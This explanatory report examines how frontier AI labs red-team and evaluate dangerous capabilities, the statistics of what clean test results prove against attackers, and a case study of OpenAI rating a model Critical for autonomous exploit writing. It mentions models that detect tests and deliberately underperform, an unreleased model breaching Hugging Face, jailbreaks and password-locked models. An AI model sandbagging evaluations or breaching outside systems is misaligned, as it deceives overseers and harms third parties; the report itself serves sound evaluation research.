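# Red-teaming and capability evaluation at frontier AI labs, and whether the results keep up with attackers

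## Capability evaluations, red teams and attacker capability

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a new model, they test whether it could help someone do serious damage, for instance by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Some tests measure what the model can do. In others, called red-teaming, people or programs attack the model to see what they can get out of it. The labs use the results to decide what protections a model needs and whether to release it. If real attackers can get more out of the model than the testers did, the labs are basing these decisions on an underestimate of the risk.

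### Three kinds of test

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when the testers push it to do its best. Labs usually run it before they add safeguards (the trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account controls that limit misuse). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, uses the term "maximal capability evaluation" in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. Labs use the evaluation to find the upper limit of a harmful ability, so that they know which safeguards they need.

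Testers can measure a model's hacking ability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that a program can usually score, or with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve something planted there. A cyber range is a more elaborate test that simulates a computer network so that testers can try attacks safely. In its report on cyber risk, the Frontier Model Forum finds weaknesses in all three. A capture-the-flag exercise gives the model a clear goal that a real attacker would have to work out. A cyber range may have no defenders. Benchmarks suffer from contamination, where a model scores higher because it met the test material in training, and from saturation, where scores are so high that the test no longer distinguishes between models. Some testers report a time horizon instead of a score. This is the length of task, measured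 by how long it takes a human, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

In capability red-teaming, experts investigate what harm a model could do or help with, without a fixed list of tasks. A security researcher might spend days working with a model to find flaws in a web browser, following promising leads and producing a finding more than a score. This work can reveal dangers that nobody thought to include in a benchmark, and other testers can then measure them systematically.

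In safeguard red-teaming, testers try to get forbidden help from a model with its protections switched on, to learn whether an outsider could get that help from the released product. They look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give help its safeguards should block. But a test may cover only part of the product. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that screen traffic in the live service, so it describes the results as measuring one layer of protection.

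Many documents use "red-teaming" for both practices, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the field has no agreement on the term's scope. The ambiguity matters when a red team finds nothing. If the safeguards were off, the result is some evidence that the model lacks the ability. If they were on, it is evidence about the safeguards, and the model's underlying ability remains unknown. Neither inference is strong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risk does not show that the risk is low, because results vary with the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use.

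### Elicitation and threat models

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing budget and extra training that testers or attackers use to bring out a model's full ability. For example, a scaffold is a program that lets a model run commands, read the output and try again, so the model can search for a software flaw instead of only describing how to do so in a chat window. The token budget, which is the amount of text the model may read and write during a task, also matters because a model that runs out halfway may score the same as one that could never have finished.

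Refusals also make scores hard to interpret, because a model that declines to write an attack program fails the task whether or not it could have written one. Labs therefore measure ability on a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for testing for severe risks, calls for the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffolds. If OpenAI plans to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), testers should also try training it further, since anyone who downloads the weights can do the same.

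How hard evaluators should push a model depends on the threat model, a description of who might attack, with what resources, by what route and to what end. The Forum's taxonomy gives two examples: someone who abuses a model through its programming interface, and a thief who has the weights but lacks the computing power or data to retrain the model much. The Forum advises labs to test against a specific attacker like these rather than one with unlimited resources. That is reasonable, since an attacker without limits could do almost anything, but a reassuring result then applies only to the attacker the lab chose.

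### What an attacker can achieve with a model

Attacker capability is what a given attacker can achieve with a model, given their skill, money, time and access. It has four ingredients:

- the model's ability, which capability evaluations try to measure;
- the attacker's elicitation, or how much of that ability their prompts, tools and computing budget bring out;
- access past the safeguards, for example through a jailbreak or a copy of the weights;
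- the attacker's own skill, money and time.

Everything on this list except the model's underlying ability can change while the model stays the same. Suppose a student with some programming experience wants to break into a small company's network. In January, a commercial model refuses to help. In March, a jailbreak circulates online and the refusals stop, but the student can't carry out most of the advice. In May, somebody releases a free scaffold that lets the model operate the tools itself. In July, the student teams up with someone who has done this before and can pay for weeks of computing. The lab hasn't changed the model since January, so a capability evaluation rerun in July with January's settings would give about the same score.

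OpenAI measured one such change for the Astra system card. It tested the model against automated attackers that could read its answers and adjust their approach over several turns, and it reported how often the defence held at different attacker budgets. The defence holds against a budget of *n* attempts only if the model gives no unsafe help in any of them. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working (an invented figure), the defence would hold 99% of the time against a single attempt and about 37% of the time against a hundred, since 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

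Attackers differ in skill at least as much as in persistence. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes people who misuse AI by six attributes. Its tiers of technical skill range from people who can only write prompts, to people who run models on their own machines and build infrastructure around them, to people who alter a model's weights. The paper says that many of the most serious outcomes can't be achieved by simply asking a model, because they require systematic probing and chaining several capabilities together over time.

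A test of the model alone leaves out the person using it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety testing relies on benchmarks and red-teaming when it should focus on how much a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm, beyond what conventional tools already allow. Researchers usually measure this with an uplift trial, which compares people who have a model's help with people who do not. In biology, one group might work through steps of a laboratory protocol with the model while another has only web search. The difference in their success is an estimate of how much the model helps people with that level of skill and that much time.

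### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a lab's safety policy requires stronger protections. OpenAI's framework has two, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI summarizes a High model as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical model as one that could introduce unprecedented pathways. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

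The cybersecurity wording needs some vocabulary. An exploit is a working way to take advantage of a software flaw. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers, who therefore have no repair for it. Hardened systems are ones whose owners have set them up to resist attack. OpenAI defines the two levels as follows:

- High: the model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" would count, and so would finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" automatically.
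- Critical: equipped with tools and with no human stepping in, the model can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems". Alternatively, it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from nothing more than a general goal.

A model rated High needs safeguards against misuse before outside release, and one rated Critical also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI has elsewhere described High as the ability to develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or to help meaningfully with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. By that description, High already includes some zero-days, and much of the difference between High and Critical is in breadth and autonomy. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, High in *Responding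 to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model it had rated Critical.

OpenAI may change these definitions. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI still used the wording above when it rated Astra in September.

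Neither cybersecurity level specifies an attacker, but OpenAI's High threshold for biology does. A model reaches it by giving a "novice" (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Amazon's cyber threshold likewise refers to a moderately skilled person with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. The Forum compared its members' cyber thresholds and found that they mostly concern low-skilled attackers and fully automated attacks. The policies generally have no thresholds for use by skilled, well-funded groups, though such groups may be able to do the most harm. The Forum also found no shared definition of words like "significant" and "meaningful", so each company has to judge for itself how much help crosses a threshold.

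### Early history

Red-teaming is older than capability evaluation. It came to AI from computer security, where organisations hire people to attack their own systems. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) notes that AI red-teamers still draw on those techniques. OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). In October 2023 a US executive order defined AI red-teaming as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer. The definition covered discriminatory outputs, unexpected behaviour and misuse, but did not refer to any set level of ability.

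Capability thresholds came with the companies' safety policies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and the first appeared that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023. Sixteen companies committed to such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and by December 2025 twelve had published one. Nine of the twelve included capability thresholds, and seven included a commitment to elicit the model's full capabilities.

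Once a policy tied release to a threshold, labs needed evidence about both the model and its protections. Under the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI first runs automated evaluations and puts the results in a Capabilities Report. Expert red-teaming is one of several "deep dives" that can check those results. If the model crosses a threshold, a Safeguards Report describes how severe harm could occur and how well the protections work. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders that recommends what to do, and the company's leadership decides. But if the automated scores stay below preset levels, the panel may recommend no further action, so a low score can end the process before anyone looks at the safeguards.

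### Two meanings of "tracking attackers"

The claim that evaluations track attackers might mean that scores rise when attackers improve, or that scores set an upper limit on what attackers can do, so that no attacker covered by the threat model gets more out of the model than the testers did.

An evaluation can track changes in attackers' capability without setting an upper limit on it, and vice versa. Scores on a benchmark run with a small token budget could rise from one model to the next in step with what criminals achieve, yet understate it every time. A lab that spends far more on elicitation than any criminal could afford might establish an upper limit that holds for years, without showing whether criminals are improving.

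Evaluation scores can provide early warning as long as they rise and fall with what attackers can do. Releasing a model without extra safeguards because it scored below a threshold requires the score to be an upper bound on what attackers can get from the model, since an attacker who gets more out of it than the testers did may already exceed the threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on roughly this point, asking whether they justify their elicitation as thorough enough to match that of likely attackers. One framework scored 75%, and the reviewers wanted more detail on its assumptions about attackers' resources.

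OpenAI wants its tests to approximate "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors", which sounds like an upper bound. But it also regards any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use, because scaffolds and elicitation methods keep improving. If that is right, a score below the threshold cannot by itself rule out an attacker above it, and OpenAI has to add some allowance for future progress. It writes that it takes this uncertainty into account but gives no figure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives a rate of harm below which no passive benchmark of feasible size is large enough for a clean result to support a bound.

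## What a test result can prove about an attacker

If a tester gets a model to break into a server, the model can break into that server. A failed attempt shows only that this tester, with this budget, did not get the model to do it. The model may lack the ability, or the tester may have written poor prompts, chosen the wrong tools or stopped too early.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds. Its example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of one type of software flaw in a benchmark, and 71% after another team gave it a better scaffold. Some official testers report their results as lower bounds. After running Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on cyber ranges, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that the model was "at least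 capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks. AISI had allowed 100 million tokens and expected better results with more.

### How much a clean result is worth

A failure is still some evidence that the ability is missing, and Kaur shows how to calculate how much. Suppose a tester worries that a model gives harmful help on 1 prompt in 1,000, but would accept half that rate. The tester runs 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used benchmark of harmful requests, and gets no harmful answers. The chance of this result is 0.999^520, or 59%, if the rate is 1 in 1,000, and 0.9995^520, or 77%, if the rate is half that. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77, and multiplying the prior odds of the higher rate by this ratio gives the new odds. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should lower the chance of the higher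 rate only from 50% to 44%.

The same 520 prompts are much more informative about common harms. If the worrying rate is 1 in 100 and the acceptable rate is again half that, the likelihood ratio falls to 0.07, and a 50% suspicion drops to about 7%.

A tester can also turn a clean result into an upper bound without choosing two rates to compare. The bound is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. For 520 prompts that is 0.57%, or about one harmful answer in 174. Kaur gives the chance that a model passes with no harmful answers at all, for several true rates and test sizes:

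| True rate of harmful answers | 520 prompts | 5,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 60.7% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 95.1% | 36.8% |

How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds that a model is unsafe, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, should release it only once those odds fall to 1 in 100. This takes 915 prompts with clean results if the worrying rate is 1 in 100, but 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the largest feasible benchmark and finds that a clean result can't even halve the odds once the worrying rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. The tester still gets an upper bound of about 3 in 100,000, but at that rate an attacker who sent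 a million such prompts would expect thirty successes.

These figures hold only if the prompts are independent, and benchmark prompts often aren't. Authors tend to write many variants of the same template, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the next. If the prompts come in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers in a group, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

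The bound covers only prompts like those in the test, which is a more serious problem for anyone interested in attackers. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user messages and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the messages. But the messages came from ordinary users, so the benchmarks might still resemble real attacks quite well. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic to check this against.

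### Campaigns and positive controls

A skilled red team adjusts each prompt based on the previous answer rather than working through a fixed list. In the calculation, an expert who sends a hundred prompts this way has run one trial, because a wrong idea at the start can make all hundred fail together. A second trial means starting again without shared notes, using either a different person or an automated attacker with a new random seed. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method in their own favour by counting each prompt in a campaign as a separate trial.

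One campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of benchmark prompts. The amount depends on how often the campaign would report a harm if the model were dangerous and how often it would report one if the model were acceptable. Kaur measures this evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds that the model is dangerous. If the two rates are 0.9 and 0.1, a campaign that reports no harm gives log2(0.9/0.1) = 3.17 bits, which cuts those odds by a factor of nine. A benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts to match this when the worrying rate is 1 in 1,000.

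Now suppose the procedure succeeds against a dangerous model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 85% of the time. This could happen if the graders counted ordinary textbook information as dangerous help, so that nearly every model failed. Five clean campaigns with this procedure give only 2.92 bits, less than a single campaign with the better one. A report that gave only the attack success rate against a dangerous model would make the two procedures look equally good, because that rate is 90% for both. The strength of the evidence depends on discrimination, which is how differently a procedure behaves on dangerous and acceptable models.

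To estimate the 0.9, testers need a positive control, which is a reference model they know has the ability. They run the same campaign on it repeatedly and count how often they find the ability. If the red team found it in only 30% of campaigns, and reported harm in 10% of campaigns against an acceptable model, a clean campaign would multiply the odds by 0.78, making it about as weak as evidence as the 520 prompts above.

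Testers can build such a control by hiding an ability on purpose. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation* (Krasheninnikov, 2024) describes "password-locked" models, which show their normal ability only when the prompt contains a password. Testers can then check whether their methods recover the ability without the password. But methods that work on an artificial lock may not work on whatever holds back an ordinary model. Testers also can't build this control for an ability they don't know how to produce, so it is of little help with the most advanced attacks.

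Kaur writes that labs routinely build reference models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. The campaign rates in the paper are therefore illustrative rather than measured on a real red team. The other rate is even harder to estimate because it requires a model that everyone accepts as safe enough. Kaur also acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary (the rule behind the upper bound dates from 1983) and that adaptive testing would overturn the results if it could find rare harms with far fewer trials than the formulas require. Testers could then establish more than the paper's limit allows.

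A harm rate depends on the procedure as well as the model, so a tester's bound on that rate doesn't apply to an attacker who uses a different procedure.

### Unequal budgets

An attacker who uses the same procedure as a tester may still try it more times. Suppose a model completes an attack in 2% of independent attempts. A tester who tries ten times has an 18% chance (1 − 0.98^10) of seeing at least one success, and so will probably report that the model can't do it. An attacker who tries 500 times has a more than 99.99% chance (1 − 0.98^500) of succeeding at least once.

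The tester's ten failures are consistent with this, because at 95% confidence they rule out only success rates above 26% per attempt. To show at the same confidence that an attacker has less than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts, the tester needs about 2,160 straight failures. Showing that the chance is below 5% takes about 29,200, or 58 times as many attempts as the attacker makes. A lab can run that many tests of short jailbreak prompts, but hardly that many attacks on a simulated network that each take hours.

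The arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. For each problem or request, the chance of failing every time fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average over all of them usually improved much more slowly, because a few had tiny success rates and needed far more attempts.

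More recent models show the same pattern. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 250 software projects with planted security flaws to find and repair. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 64.2% of single attempts. If each attempt had the same 64.2% chance of success on every project, four attempts would have solved about 98% of them, but they solved 72.8%. Astra repaired 138 projects in every attempt and 68 in none, so retrying made a difference on only the other 44. These tasks are defensive, so the numbers don't transfer directly to attacks.

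Repeated failure doesn't prove that a task is impossible either. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) applies this caution to its own results. A small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. Two variants of the agent then solved seven of those tasks in eight further runs, leaving 76 unsolved after sixteen runs.

An average success rate of 2% can describe very different situations. Every company's network might fall to 2% of attempts, or one network in fifty might always fall and the rest never. An attacker who makes 500 attempts on one particular company will almost certainly get in in the first case, but has a 2% chance in the second. A criminal who will take any victim can instead make one attempt on each of 500 companies, and will almost certainly get into at least one in either case. To tell these situations apart, testers have to repeat each task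 many times and report the results for each task separately.

Real attackers also learn from their failures, which the formula leaves out. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) presents a better way to predict success over many attempts from a small sample, partly by devoting more of the sample to the hardest problems. The paper states that its method assumes independent attempts with a fixed chance of success. It excludes attempts in which a model reflects on its mistakes, repairs code after seeing it fail, or adapts a jailbreak to the last refusal. An attacker who uses these methods may need far fewer than 500 attempts.

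Testers can partly get around the budget problem by recording more than success or failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimated how likely each query was to produce a harmful answer, even when the model had not given one. They took the ten most dangerous queries in a small test, fitted a curve to their probabilities and extended it to a larger number of queries. When they extended it from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecast of the worst query's probability was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse cases. Such a forecast is more informative than a report of "no harmful outputs observed", but the larger set contained the same kind of queries as the small one, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt.

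### When a red team can stand in for attackers

None of this rules out an upper bound on a particular group of attackers. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what such a bound would require. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, has the developer replace the people it worries about with a "bounding adversary", a red team at least as dangerous as they are. If the red team can't do serious harm with the model, then neither can they. The argument needs four premises:

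1. The test task resembles the harmful task, or consists of easier parts of it.
2. The red team is at least as capable as the attackers it represents.
3. The model shows the red team its full ability.
4. The model and the conditions of its use stay the same between the test and the attack.

Showing that a test resembles the real harm is hard. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) outlines how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to add much cyber risk. The developer would test the easiest harmful scenarios, such as helping a technically minded non-expert perform like a junior security specialist. The argument is that a model that can't do this is unlikely to enable anything harder. The paper also recommends measuring how people at both levels do on the same tasks with only a web search, as a baseline for interpreting scores.

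Performance on easy tasks is a less reliable guide to performance on hard ones for AI models than for people, because models' abilities are uneven. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest overall score in the repair tests by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, yet GPT-6 Astra solved 17 tasks that Opus failed in all four attempts. Barnett and Thiergart add that testers can only look for dangers they have thought of, and a model may be good at something no human expert would have tried.

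A model will show its full ability in a test only if the developer removes whatever would make it underperform. Redwood Research describes two ways a developer can argue that it has done this. The developer can prompt a helpful-only model, list the ways it might still underperform, and argue that its training removed most of them and that the rest are unlikely. Or the developer can train the model on the dangerous task itself. This works if the underperformance also appears during that training, the training penalises it, and the penalty eliminates it.

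One worry is that a model may deliberately underperform on a test. Some models can already tell a test from real use and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Redwood Research is also concerned about more ordinary failures, such as training a model to copy human experts, which may hold it back if its best strategy isn't a human one. AI agents can work differently from people, and in one set of research tasks they checked their score about eight times as often.

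### Who has the advantage

Whether the red team is as capable as the attackers depends mostly on labour and skill. Redwood Research imagines a red team of 100 full-time contractors. They would probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model, and each contractor would probably be more skilled. So it seems reasonable to assume that the red team is as capable as attackers of this kind.

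Testers inside a lab can also switch off the safeguards, train the model further and work on it before anyone outside has access. An outsider has to spend time getting past refusals and may lose an account. Barnett and Thiergart, who argue that evaluations generally can't establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities, accept that this kind of access could in principle let evaluators outperform attackers, and so assess the risk of misuse. They don't think evaluations achieved this in 2024. They also note that the advantage lasts only as long as the lab keeps the weights secure.

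A lab can't be sure its tests match what a government could get from a model. Goemans and colleagues want testers to use the best available elicitation methods when the threat is a skilled group, but a state may have a private collection of software flaws to train the model on, which a lab can't reproduce. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the skills of such groups are classified, so testers don't know what they have to beat. They also wrote in 2024 that a skilled group might find it easier to attack directly than to get a model to help. They made an exception for models that exceed human ability or automate attacks cheaply, and that exception matters more now that OpenAI has rated a model Critical.

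Attackers also have more time than testers. A lab tests a model for some weeks before release, and then far more people can work on it for as long as it is available. Their scaffolds improve and their computing gets cheaper as the months pass. Extra computing alone can change a test result. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's cyber suite were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Redwood Research concedes that a developer probably can't build a red team that matches the whole machine learning research community, but argues that the team can keep up with a lone terrorist by reading the same published research. This is right about published methods, provided the lab reruns its tests when they appear. But if criminals sell or share a technique privately, one skilled person's discovery can make many unskilled attackers more capable before any tester hears of it.

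Redwood Research deals with changing conditions by having the developer treat them as fixed between tests, and test again when tools or training methods improve. The tests must come often enough that attackers can't gain much between them, and the lab must be able to restrict the model if a new result is worse. Goemans and colleagues suggest leaving a margin by setting the capability threshold low enough that some later improvement won't make the model dangerous. For a model on the lab's own servers, the margin has to last only until the lab has run the next test and responded to the result. A lab that has published the weights can't recall them, so its margin has to cover every method that anyone develops for as long as people use the model.

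## A case study of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI warned that Astra, still in development, might have dangerous hacking abilities. It released the model on 3 September. In the four weeks in between, OpenAI used benchmarks and expert tests to settle Astra's risk rating, which determined what the model's safeguards had to withstand. The documents OpenAI published during this period don't date every test, but they show how one result led to the next.

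### The first warning

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) explains why Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was rated no higher than High. Sol could find flaws and build parts of exploits, but in testing it could not carry out a whole attack on a hardened target by itself. OpenAI concluded that models were still better at finding and repairing flaws than at using them in real attacks, so broad access would help defenders more than attackers. It added that this advantage might shrink.

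The advantage was in doubt a month later, when OpenAI announced after a few days of testing Astra that, based on preliminary results and expert assessments, it could not rule out the Critical level. Axios reported the same day, citing OpenAI, that the company would expand its safety testing and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security rules (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

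This is a cautious way to use a threshold because acting on the possibility let OpenAI tighten its controls without first working out how capable Astra was.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the effects inside the company. From 7 August, automated monitors had to watch every use of Astra with tools. Many training and testing jobs stayed on hold until engineers moved them to better isolated systems. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The company also paused some training for two weeks, which it links to both Astra's test results and the breach at Hugging Face.

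### Replacing saturated tests

OpenAI's older hacking tests did not help it decide between High and Critical. OpenAI retired two that it had used to assess the High level, an internal capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench (a set of known flaws in web applications), because both were saturated. A model that solves nearly everything on a test might be just past the High threshold or far beyond it.

The company replaced them with four public benchmarks and two internal ones. Some of the new tests separate Astra from its predecessor much better than others:

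| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | find flaws in the engines that run web pages' code | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| SRE-Bench | work out how programs function without their source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | break software like that in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

SRE-Bench was new to OpenAI's system cards, but Astra had already almost saturated it. The scores in the table are for up to four attempts per program. Sandbox Bench leaves more room for improvement. All but one of the vulnerabilities in it were zero-days, so a model couldn't have relied on published descriptions of them.

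In biology, Astra passed three of the four tests for the High level, and OpenAI suspects that two of those three are saturated. The results still justify treating the model as High, but saturated tests can't measure further growth in its ability. For the Critical level, OpenAI is retiring two of its three biology tests and adding three that use unpublished laboratory results, which can't have been in a model's training data. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four tests now in use. OpenAI calls the thresholds for the new tests preliminary and set them partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

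Scores on an old test can't be compared with scores on its replacement, because the tasks differ. OpenAI partly made up for this by also running GPT-5.6 Sol on most of the new tests.

### ExploitBench and the flaw Astra remembered

The most prominent of the new benchmarks, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), measures how far a model gets from a known flaw towards a working exploit. It contains 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and Edge, all of which Google had already fixed. The model gets the source code, the fix and a short description of the flaw, but no example of an exploit.

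The benchmark breaks the work into 16 steps in five tiers. From lowest to highest, the tiers require the model to reach the faulty code, trigger the fault, gain limited control inside the engine, extend that control beyond the engine, and run code of its own choosing. A program checks each step using random values that change every time, so a model can't earn credit by falsely claiming success. Partial credit shows where a model gets stuck, which a pass-or-fail score wouldn't show.

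In May 2026 most models got stuck well below the top. Lee and Brumley gave nine models three attempts at each of the 41 flaws, with up to 300 rounds of thinking and tool use per attempt. None of the eight publicly available models ran its own code in the standard setup, though GPT-5.5 did so on one flaw when it used OpenAI's own coding tool. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, did so on 18 flaws.

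Less than four months later, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort it tested. OpenAI pools five attempts at each flaw and gives full marks if any of them ends with the model running its own code. A perfect score means the model produced at least one complete exploit for every flaw, but not that every attempt succeeded. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, charts the average share of steps a model completes per attempt. A model that completed all 16 steps in one attempt and only four in each of the other four would score 100% by OpenAI's method and 40% by Epoch's. The pooled score is more relevant than the average unless an attacker gets only one chance.

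OpenAI also found a reason to distrust the 100%. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been shown. It then recalled a different published flaw in V8 and used that to run its own code, so its success came partly from memory.

A criminal attacking people whose browsers are out of date could use a flaw the model remembered just as well as one it found by reasoning. But published flaws are of little use against a fully updated browser, because its maintainers have repaired them. The Critical level concerns fully updated systems, so OpenAI needed a test that the model couldn't pass from memory.

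It built one from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the period that Astra's training data covers. It later ran two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on both sets:

| Model | ExploitBench | Fresh flaws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 31.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 81.7% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 43.4% | 0% |

The fall from 100% to 31.5% may not be the effect of contamination, because the two columns use different scoring. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress and pools attempts, while the fresh set counts only complete exploits. The 31.5% is presumably an average over repeated attempts, since a simple share of 20 flaws would come in steps of 5%. The new flaws may also be harder. To isolate the effect of contamination, OpenAI would have to score both sets in the same way and match them for difficulty, and it hasn't published such a comparison.

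Comparisons within a column are safer. Astra succeeded nearly six times as often as GPT-6 Sol on the fresh flaws, so its advantage isn't just a better memory for old ones. OpenAI also reported that Astra discovered two zero-days while working on the known flaws and used them in its exploits. Discovering unknown flaws is part of the Critical definition, but ExploitBench wasn't designed to measure it.

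Once descriptions of the 20 flaws in the fresh set and their fixes spread across the web, a later model's training data may include them, and OpenAI will have to collect new flaws.

### Experts who were not allowed to help

Even the fresh set started with flaws that someone else had found. To test whether Astra could both find and exploit flaws, OpenAI had it attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel (the core that controls the rest of the system) in a laboratory while OpenAI's security experts watched.

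A security researcher working with a model usually improves the result by pointing the model to promising code, contributing ideas and stopping it from following dead ends. OpenAI forbade this help because the Critical definition concerns what a model can do without human intervention. OpenAI's experts could still supervise for safety and check the results. The ban on help made the exercise less like ordinary capability red-teaming and more like a capability evaluation with two very long tasks.

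Astra received a goal, the source code, working copies of the software, common analysis tools and access to the web. It could divide the work among up to 64 subagents, which are further instances of the model. After 29 hours it had an exploit that broke out of the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page's code and the rest of the computer. The experts then determined that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which it did in another 12 hours. In the operating system test, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine in less than 12 hours.

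The extra 12 hours on the browser considerably strengthened the case for the rating, because without them anyone could have objected that Astra had beaten a weakened target. The correction also shows how easily a test can overstate a result, since even OpenAI's experts learned about the missing protections only after Astra had succeeded.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The saturated tests could show only that Astra was at least High. ExploitBench showed that it could turn a wide range of known flaws into exploits, and the fresh set showed that this didn't depend on memory. The expert tests showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in real products without guidance.

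Whether this fully meets the definition depends on how strictly one reads the word "many". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains the rating in terms of unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems", and the expert tests covered two. The zero-days in V8 and the ten successes on Sandbox Bench add to the count, but OpenAI protects several of the components targeted in Sandbox Bench with further layers in its own systems. The browser attack is better evidence for the alternative condition, a new kind of attack carried out from only a general goal, because Astra developed a complete attack from little more than an objective. OpenAI doesn't specify which condition it relied on. Since wrongly rating the model High could have meant releasing it with safeguards that were too weak, it seems right that OpenAI didn't wait for evidence from more systems.

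The expert tests are also a poor measure of how fast a skilled attacker could work with Astra. The attacker would do what OpenAI's experts were forbidden to do, and so might need far less than 41 hours.

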